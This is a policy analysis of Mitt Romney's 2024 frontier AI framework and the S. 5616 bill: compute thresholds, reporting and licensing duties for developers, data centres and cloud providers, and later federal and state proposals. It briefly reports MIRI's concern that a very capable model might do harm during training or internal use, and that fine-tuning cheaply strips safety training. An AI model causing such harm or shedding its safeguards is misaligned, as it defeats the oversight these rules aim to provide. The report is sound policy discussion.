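# Compute thresholds, reporting and licensing in Mitt Romney's frontier AI framework

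## What the senators proposed and why

In April 2024 four United States senators proposed that the federal government oversee the AI models trained with the most computing power. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and the independent Angus King of Maine. Their two-page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), in the AGORA policy archive, dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power to report big customers, and developers to notify a federal body before they began training and get a licence before releasing a covered model. In December 2024 the four, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence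 Act of 2024*, U.S. Senate bill S. 5616. The bill, which Congress never voted on, replaced the licence with a power to block a release.

Both texts use training compute to pick out models. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that this takes. Both texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking its maker, which is why the senators worry so much about theft and leaks. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to draw harmful or unexpected output from a model before a real adversary does. "Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable models of its day, but the framework uses the term only for a model above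 the 10^26 threshold that is either general-purpose or intended for work in one of the dangerous fields.

### The executive order behind the framework

The senators took their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act to require reports to the government from companies that were building powerful general models or planned to. These companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from intruders, who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share their red-teaming results. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23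 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes.

The order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines sat in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, but a cluster this large could still produce a model above the threshold within weeks.

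Unlike the order's duties on developers and cluster owners, its duties on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing over the internet, depended on further rules. The order told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify who their customers were. All of these provisions concerned reporting, and none gave an official the power to stop a release.

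President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, *Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. The senators had asked for a "permanent framework" nine months earlier, and the revocation is a strong argument for creating one by statute. The bill's definitions included the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, so the threshold would have survived the revocation if the bill had become law.

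In June 2026, the Trump administration addressed part of this subject in Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies to assess how advanced models might be used in cyber defence and attack, and to work with the private sector on security.

### From a hearing to a bill

The bill's findings trace the idea to *Advanced Technology* (2023), a hearing that the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight held on 19 September of that year. Hassan chaired it, and Romney was the senior Republican. His prepared text, *Opening Statement* (Romney, 2023), began with the importance of innovation to American strength and with China's bid for supremacy. When he spoke, he said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful.

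Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave the testimony closest to what the senators proposed the following April. He wanted oversight of hardware, training and release, the same three stages that their framework covers. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report them and check who was running very large computations. Developers would secure their models against theft. An independent assessor would examine each frontier model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and could block the release of any model that was not safe enough.

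The framework leaves out Alstott's other main request, which was to make companies that synthesise genetic material screen their customers and orders. The omission matters because another witness, Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the senators that screening DNA orders probably deserved a higher priority. He doubted that chatbots changed much for would-be makers of biological weapons, because the information barrier was "already extremely low". Alstott disagreed about the trend, but RAND had not yet finished its experiment comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI, so nobody at the hearing could say how large the danger was.

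The senators sided with Alstott. On 16 April 2024 they wrote to the Senate's AI working group, made up of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The Office of Senator Angus King published the full letter in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The senators partly accepted Murdick's point, agreeing that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online. They saw the danger in putting that knowledge into one tool that non-experts could question in plain language. They also cited Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another committee that a small group working in secret might one day use such tools to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Most of this evidence was a forecast of what future models might do, though forecasts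 are a fair kind of evidence for a proposal limited to future models.

The announcement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, gave the public until 17 May to respond. The sponsors introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* on 19 December 2024, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended fifteen days later, on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had chosen not to run again, left the Senate the same day. The American Institute of Physics's science policy tracker lists only one action on the bill, its introduction. The sponsors probably did not expect it to go further, as Romney called it a starting point for discussion with Congress and the incoming administration.

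None of the four who stayed in the Senate appears to have reintroduced the proposal. Reed has since worked on a different AI problem. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards around use* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) describes a measure on how the Defense Department uses the technology. The nearest thing to a successor in the Senate is a bipartisan bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting in September 2026, according to Semafor. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks.

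### The sponsors' case

The senators' argument rests on how little they proposed to regulate. Their announcements describe the models in question as "still yet to be developed". The letter acknowledges disinformation, fraud, bias, lost privacy, threats to elections and threats to jobs, and leaves all of them to other legislation. It asks only for protection against catastrophic misuse. The bill turns that restraint into law: the official in charge may not require developers to use its evaluation to test for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. (Radiological risks, such as a dirty bomb, were new in the bill.)

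The proposal was meant to leave everyone else unaffected. New requirements must not "bar new entrants", a phrase that appears in both the letter and the bill. This holds for small AI developers, who would never come near the threshold. It is less true of chip sellers and cloud providers, who would have to identify and vet foreign buyers under know-your-customer rules even if they never trained a model.

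The senators also presented oversight as compatible with staying ahead of China, and they emphasized this more over the eight months between the two texts. A proposal to "mitigate extreme risks" became a bill for "preserving American dominance". In April, Romney spoke of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, includes nearly the same sentence from him but omits humanity at large. It also promises a presumption of approval for new models. The duties on developers changed too, but the change of tone suggests that the sponsors knew which audience they had to win over after the 2024 election.

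Romney has continued to make this argument since leaving office. On 24 November 2026, he wrote on X that the country had rushed AI along without safeguards to stay ahead of China, while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead (KSL, *As US pushes to 'win' AI race, politicians and groups call for regulation*). "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse," he added. He offered no evidence of corruption, but his complaint about inconsistency doesn't depend on it. If the race with China is the reason to go without safeguards, selling China the chips it needs to win undermines that reason.

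### Who would be in charge

At the 2023 hearing, Romney doubted that senators could ever write the technical rules themselves. He said he understood about half of what the witnesses recommended, then added that half might be an overstatement. He said a chief executive would first decide whom to put in charge and let that person hire the experts. Alstott replied that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system likely to get millions of people killed, and he named an independent agency, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy as options for taking on the job.

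The framework gave Congress four options for the oversight entity:

- An interagency body, on the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It would draw on each agency's specialists and keep the agencies coordinated.
- The Commerce Department, which could use two agencies it already has: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.
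- The Energy Department, which knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information and restricted data.
- A new agency, because frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The bill's sponsors chose the Commerce Department but gave no reason in their announcement, though some reasons are easy to guess. Biden's order had already directed developers to report to the department. Its standards agency, NIST, also housed the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The bill lets the institute give developers best practices and technical help.

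Commerce would have had 180 days from enactment to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Its head, a new under secretary with a background in national security, would need Senate confirmation. The design partly follows the CFIUS option, since the office would have to coordinate with eight named bodies, including the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, and each would have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The staff would have to include people who know AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. To recruit them, the under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal.

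Those 50 posts may be the bill's most practical provision. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the 2023 hearing that the Pentagon's AI centre, where he used to work, had authority for 100 staff. He said the military filled places there with people who might or might not know anything about AI. An office that relied only on borrowed staff could easily have the same problem. Allen also said that the US export control agency had only 300 people and faced a budget cut in real terms, which is a reason to worry about giving Commerce more work.

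The bill authorises $50 million for the office, which Congress would have had to appropriate separately. Murdick had advised starting a new body small and raising its budget in stages as it proved itself, because too much money at once leads to mistakes, and starting small and then neglecting the body is no better. The bill starts small enough but doesn't provide for staged increases.

The Commerce Department has since used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to Representative Ted Lieu in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. If so, the department was able to act without the senators' bill, though it used powers that Congress had not designed for reviewing AI models.

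Others favor different approaches, though most of them have been discussing federal AI policy in general, not S. 5616. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal think misuse is too narrow a concern. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department study loss of control and superintelligence as well, according to PYMNTS and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", thinks heavy regulation would help China, which he puts only six to nine months behind, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A 2025 paper on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, which received S. 5616, also warns against "command-and-control" policies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would regulate companies instead of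 individual models. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

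## Which models the compute threshold would cover

Most of the duties in the senators' two texts fall on the developers of covered models, so how each text defines that term largely determines who must comply. The framework, in its AGORA copy, requires a model to meet the 10^26 compute threshold and to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The U.S. Senate bill keeps the compute threshold but words the second condition a little more broadly, to include any model "designed to produce outputs relating to biology". It also requires that users in the United States have access to the model.

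The third condition is awkward because nobody outside the company can use a model that is still in training, yet the bill's safety duties begin during training and its review comes before release. The sponsors presumably meant to cover models intended for American users, but they didn't write that into the bill.

The bill also treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as its developer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often for a particular job, and it can be cheap. A start-up that adapted a downloadable covered model for legal work would seem to take on the same duties as the company that built it, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to bar new entrants.

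A model must meet both parts of the test, so a small specialist model is not covered, however dangerous its specialty. Biden's executive order, which set a separate threshold a thousand times lower for biology models, would have covered one trained with 10^24 operations, but the framework and the bill would not. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, looked in mid-2025 for biology models above even 10^25 operations and found none. The senators' clause on specialist biology models would therefore have applied to no models, although biology was the field where they most feared misuse.

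### What 10^26 operations takes

A chip of the class of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the senators wrote, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption:

- One chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- It would need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or some 2.9 million days, to reach the threshold.
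- A cluster of 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 previous-generation chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Those chips were about a third as fast as the newer ones. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of the compute set by the threshold, so in April 2024 a threshold of 10^26 would have applied to the next generation of models.

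The threshold of 10^26 operations is much easier to reach now. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform that many operations in a little over four days.

### Why count operations at all

The best argument for the threshold is that a developer can apply it before training. A company has to plan a large training run and secure the chips for it, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, but not what the model will be able to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, made this point in its response to the senators' request for comments. MIRI (2024) would ideally replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, but acknowledged that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training.

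A developer can also calculate a model's training compute from the chips used, their speed and the length of the run. Officials would find the figure harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on self-reported figures. Outsiders can only estimate compute. When Epoch infers a model's training compute from its test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

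The threshold also spares small developers, at least those who build their own models, because reaching it takes 30,000 advanced chips running for three months. Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through ingenuity.

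### How a capable model can stay below the line

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI told the senators that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve four times between April 2024, when the framework appeared, and December 2026. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would now take a sixteenth as many, about 6 × 10^24. By the earlier calculation, fewer than 2,000 chips could train it in the same 96 days.

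A newer figure suggests a similar pace. The Chinese company Moonshot AI claims that its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as the Kimi K2 of a year earlier, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every nine months. Moonshot's figure is self-reported, and neither figure measures the skills that would help someone make a weapon. The compute needed for those skills may not fall at the same rate.

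Distillation, as the industry loosely uses the term, is another way to save compute. A developer has a strong model produce many answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch roughly estimates that this can cut the compute needed several-fold, and by much more if the developer cares about only a few narrow skills. The senators were worried about a few narrow skills, so the larger saving matters here. However, Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities, and frontier companies can withhold their best models from would-be copiers.

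A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing a model does when it is used. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better the longer it works. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) see this as a basic problem for thresholds like the senators', which make most sense if training compute is the main determinant of what a model can do. They expected computing at the time of use to contribute about as much. A user with money to spend could therefore get more out of a model than its training compute suggests.

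Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will stay easy to define. The bill refers only to a "total quantity of compute power". It doesn't specify whether that includes the operations used when a developer has another model write training data, or those from a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. It also doesn't specify whether a successor trained with less than 10^26 operations is covered if the company built it using a more efficient design discovered by a covered model.

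State lawmakers have addressed some of these gaps. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold but counts both original training and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as it stood that October, also covered smaller models distilled from large ones. Neither measure counts the computing done when a model is used, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes the same omission in the European Union's AI Act and in Biden's order.

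### Which models have crossed it

By Epoch AI's estimate, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, ten months after the framework. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

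Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only two have an estimate above 10^26. Several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little. The table adds some later Epoch estimates and a calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 times |
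| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | about two-thirds |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 4 × 10^25 (speculative) | two-fifths |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 (before post-training) | under a tenth |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | one twenty-fifth |

Newer and better models have not always used more compute. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had found that it could get larger gains with less compute from the training that follows. The drop may have been temporary. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading closed models of late 2026 have probably crossed the threshold, though it is hard to be sure without disclosure from their developers.

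The leading Chinese models are a more serious problem for the threshold, because their developers let anyone download the weights. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at a given moment) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and just over 32 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, which gives about 9.4 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. It would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, five times as many as DeepSeek used, so it very likely falls short.

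Yet Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that this put it fourth among 580 models. If the estimate is right, the senators' definition would have left out the strongest open-weight model then available, and open-weight models are the hardest kind for a government to recall.

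Compute is still relevant, but a threshold doesn't give much protection against the misuse the senators had in mind if it covers a capability in one company's model and misses it in a model anyone can download four months later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, a gap that had widened slightly since the previous October.

### Who could change the number, and which way

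The senators expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. In their framework, they promised that it would be re-evaluated "on a regular basis", but didn't specify who would do so. The bill gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce. At least every two years, the Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models could do in the dangerous fields. Congress would still have had to pass a law to adopt them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would also require Congress to approve any new definition.

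At the rate MIRI gives, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of eight in the two years between recommendations, before Congress begins to debate the new one. MIRI wanted the regulator itself to be able to update the threshold "nimbly", and expected the threshold to fall.

Others want higher thresholds because the number of models above any fixed threshold grows as chips improve and budgets increase. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising that threshold to 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that leaving a threshold unchanged would spread a small staff of experts over many ordinary models and burden more and more companies.

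The two sides want the threshold for different purposes. It has to rise with the frontier if it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models of the day, but it has to fall if it is meant to pick out models that could help a non-expert build a weapon, because the weapon doesn't get any harder to build as the frontier advances. The senators' stated aim was the second, which favours MIRI. But a threshold of 6 × 10^24 would have covered all 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list and many more since, including models from companies that the senators meant to leave alone.

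The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would let an official raise the threshold without going back to Congress, but not lower it. The bill directs the official to set the threshold where it best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithmic efficiency. MIRI argues for lowering the threshold because of those advances. An official who concluded that dangerous models had fallen below 10^26 could only tell Congress. The upward-only rule assures small companies that no regulator will extend the law to them, which may be why the bill includes it, but it is hard to reconcile with the bill's criterion for setting the threshold.

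### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful systems, and identifying them by their spending instead of by a number of operations. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, but a drug changes much less once it is on the market.

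They give examples of dangers that a model-by-model law would miss. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from a foreign spy, or it might run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, together as one powerful system. A spending test also covers the experiments behind a model. At the three companies that Epoch AI compared, final training runs made up a minority of the computing budget for research and development.

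They also reject capability thresholds, at least as a trigger for regulation. If a law applied only after a company found something dangerous in its model, the company would have a reason not to look. That is a good objection to MIRI's long-term preference for such thresholds, although outside testing, which MIRI also recommended, would weaken the objection.

A spending test has the obvious weakness that it can miss developers who spend little. Moonshot AI had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. A regulator with complete records of every large American budget might still learn little about the next model like it.

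The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A company must first have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). The heavier duties then depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
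| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

California's law has a similar structure, with a single revenue line of $500 million, according to the California State Assembly.

These financial tests protect small companies better than the senators' bill did. A start-up that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would not become a large developer. But the compute test comes first, so a company that never crosses the 10^26 threshold is not covered, however much it earns or spends. A specialist biology model of any size is also not covered, because the House bill applies only to general-purpose models. And since a company must meet both financial tests, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had nothing to sell yet would not count as a large developer.

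## What developers, chip sellers and cloud providers would report

The bill changed every reporting duty in the framework and added one for data centres.

| Party | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Notice before training; safeguards and cybersecurity; perhaps reports on both | No notice before training; compulsory reports on red-teaming and cybersecurity |
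| Data-centre owners | No separate duty | Owner's name and location of each very large site |
| Chip sellers and cloud providers | Report large purchases or rentals; vet all customers, "particularly" foreign ones | Vet foreign customers only, whatever the size of the order; report risky ones |

### Developers

Under the framework, a developer would have had to notify the oversight entity before training a covered model. It would also have had to build in safeguards against the listed risks and follow cybersecurity standards meant to prevent theft and early leaks. The senators left open whether developers should also report on their safeguards and cybersecurity. In AGORA's copy of the framework, developers "could be required" to do so.

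The U.S. Senate bill makes those reports compulsory but drops the notice. Officials would issue standards for red-teaming and other precautions during development, including how training data is selected and processed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or choose standards for protecting the model weights. Developers would have to follow both sets of standards and report to the AI Safety Review Office on how they had done so, but would have to give advance notice only of a release.

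The sponsors' announcement doesn't explain the change. The bill allows regulations on timing, so the Secretary of Commerce could have partly reversed the change by asking for a first report early in training. Otherwise the office might have known nothing about a new model until its developer was ready to release it.

That delay matters most to people who think the model itself could be dangerous, as well as the people using it. MIRI (2024) wanted tests during development because a very capable model might do harm during training or internal use. MIRI also wanted outside audits of safety and security, because it thought AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework". The bill goes a small way towards this by letting the office set up ways to verify a developer's cybersecurity. It has no similar provision for the red-teaming reports, though an official could check compliance during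 a review before release.

The bill treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as its developer, so these duties would apply to many users of open models, though not to those who only download and run them. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model for its own staff could avoid the pre-release review by keeping the model in-house. It would still have to red-team the model, report to Commerce and protect the weights, though protecting them would achieve little when anyone could download the originals.

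MIRI pointed out that fine-tuning can quickly and cheaply undo a model's safety training, so regulators should treat a model with public weights as if it had no such training. But someone who removes the safeguards to build a weapon won't report it to Commerce. Most reports would come from people who had done something harmless, and the bill has no exemption for small amounts of fine-tuning.

### Data centres

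The bill would require anyone who owns a data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second to report it. Biden's order used the same figure. Such a site could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

The owner of a large data centre would report only a name and a location. Biden's executive order had also asked for the site's computing power, so officials could have seen whether it was just over the threshold or several times above it. Neither the framework nor the order covers who is using the machines, which owners often rent out.

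The reporting threshold is also high, at about 100,000 H100-class chips. The bill doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, so the threshold could be perhaps 50,000 chips if officials counted the faster, less precise arithmetic that these chips can also do. By the earlier calculation, 30,000 chips could train a covered model in 96 days, so a developer could train one at a site that nobody had to report. Jeff Alstott had suggested a threshold of 10,000 chips to the senators in 2023. The bill also counts only machines in one place, so a company could split a training run between two linked sites, each below the threshold, and report neither.

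The definition may also include sites that train no models, though this hardly matters because the duty is so light. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan described the duty as one for data centres that "train the most advanced AI models", but the bill's wording seems to cover any site with the capacity to do so, including one that only runs models to answer users' questions.

### Chip sellers and cloud providers

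The framework would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI development to report large purchases or usage, perhaps with the same threshold as Biden's executive order. They would also have had to know and vet their customers, including American ones.

The bill does away with the routine reports of large orders. Sellers of advanced chips, which it identifies by their export-control categories, and cloud providers would instead follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. At a minimum, they would collect:

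- the customer's name
- the customer's internet (IP) address, where there is one
- the place where the customer will use the product
- the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it
- anything else that Commerce's officials for AI safety and export control thought appropriate

They would have to keep this information, protect customers' privacy, and identify and report customers or transactions that could pose a national security risk. They would also report to the office on how they were following the standards.

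These rules have no minimum order size, and the bill's definition of cloud services includes storage and networks as well as processing. A student in Canada who rented a cheap server to host a website would therefore have to go through the checks. Officials might have written lighter standards for such customers, but the bill doesn't require them to. This is a strange result for a proposal its sponsors presented as limited to the most advanced models.

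Yet the checks on foreign customers would miss some customers the senators surely wanted to cover. The bill defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a "United States person", a term that includes any entity organized under American law, along with its foreign branches, and any person in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent computing through it. The provider wouldn't have to ask who owned the subsidiary, because the ownership question applies only to foreign customers. The term also covers foreign visitors while they are in the United States, but not an American bank's Irish subsidiary, which would be treated as foreign.

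The narrower rule also doesn't cover Americans with bad intentions. The senators' letter had warned of a small group working in secret, and such a group could be in the United States. The framework would at least have required a seller to vet it.

### The two rules that Commerce proposed in 2024

While the senators were working on their texts, the Commerce Department tried to create similar duties by regulation. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* set out the duties on cloud providers that Biden's order had called for. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would have had to report foreign training of large models if they knew of it or were aware that it was highly probable.

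In September the bureau proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have required developers and owners of computing clusters to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. The reports would have covered their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent follow-up questions, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would have given the government much of the early notice that the senators left out of their bill three months later. They may have left it out because they thought Commerce was about to get it anyway.

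Commerce appears never to have finalized or formally withdrawn either rule. The policy archive AGORA's entry for the developer rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), listed it as not finalized in November 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025.

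The developer rule carried out Biden's order, which Trump revoked. The cloud rule was based on both that order and an earlier one that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so the revocation doesn't explain why Commerce left the rule's customer checks unfinished.

### Are the reports worth the trouble?

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) bases its case for customer checks on the fact that developers can keep their plans private but still have to get computing power from somewhere. Frontier models need so much of it that cloud companies have become a key part of the supply chain, and the United States leads the world in providing it. Oversight at that point could help the government identify risks earlier and respond to them more precisely. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the information in developers' reports was vital for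 making sure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries or non-state groups to misuse. Both arguments are predictions, and they remain untested because neither the customer-check rule nor the developer reporting rule took effect.

McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and wrote that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are still suspicions, but they show why a government would want to know who is behind a large order. The senators' bill would have required the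 seller to ask who owned Megaspeed and where it would use the chips, but not who would rent them afterwards, unless officials had added that question.

Companies that would have to check customers' identities have objected to the cost and the loss of privacy. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the cloud rule, which it expected to harm a wide range of companies, the privacy of internet users across the world and ultimately national security. The group's members have an interest in opposing the rule, but its requirements were extensive. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and looked into anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other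 Requirements*. A provider that couldn't verify a customer's identity might have had to close the account. The senators' minimum list is shorter, but it too would apply mostly to people who will never train a large model.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the developer rule's use of compute thresholds. The same objection applies to the senators' developer reports, which depend on the 10^26 threshold.

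A minimum order size would exempt most cloud customers, but it would also make evasion easier. Under the framework, a buyer could have split a large order among several sellers so that each part was too small to report. The bill avoids this problem by requiring providers to check every foreign customer. It does less about foreign clouds, because although its definition of a provider isn't limited to American companies, Commerce would have had trouble enforcing customer checks on a company with no business in the United States.

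### Chip sales and remote access in late 2026

Commerce has since done more about foreign access through export licences than through reports, although its policy has gone back and forth. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the rules for China by replacing a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review of licences. This made possible the kind of sale that Romney complained about in November.

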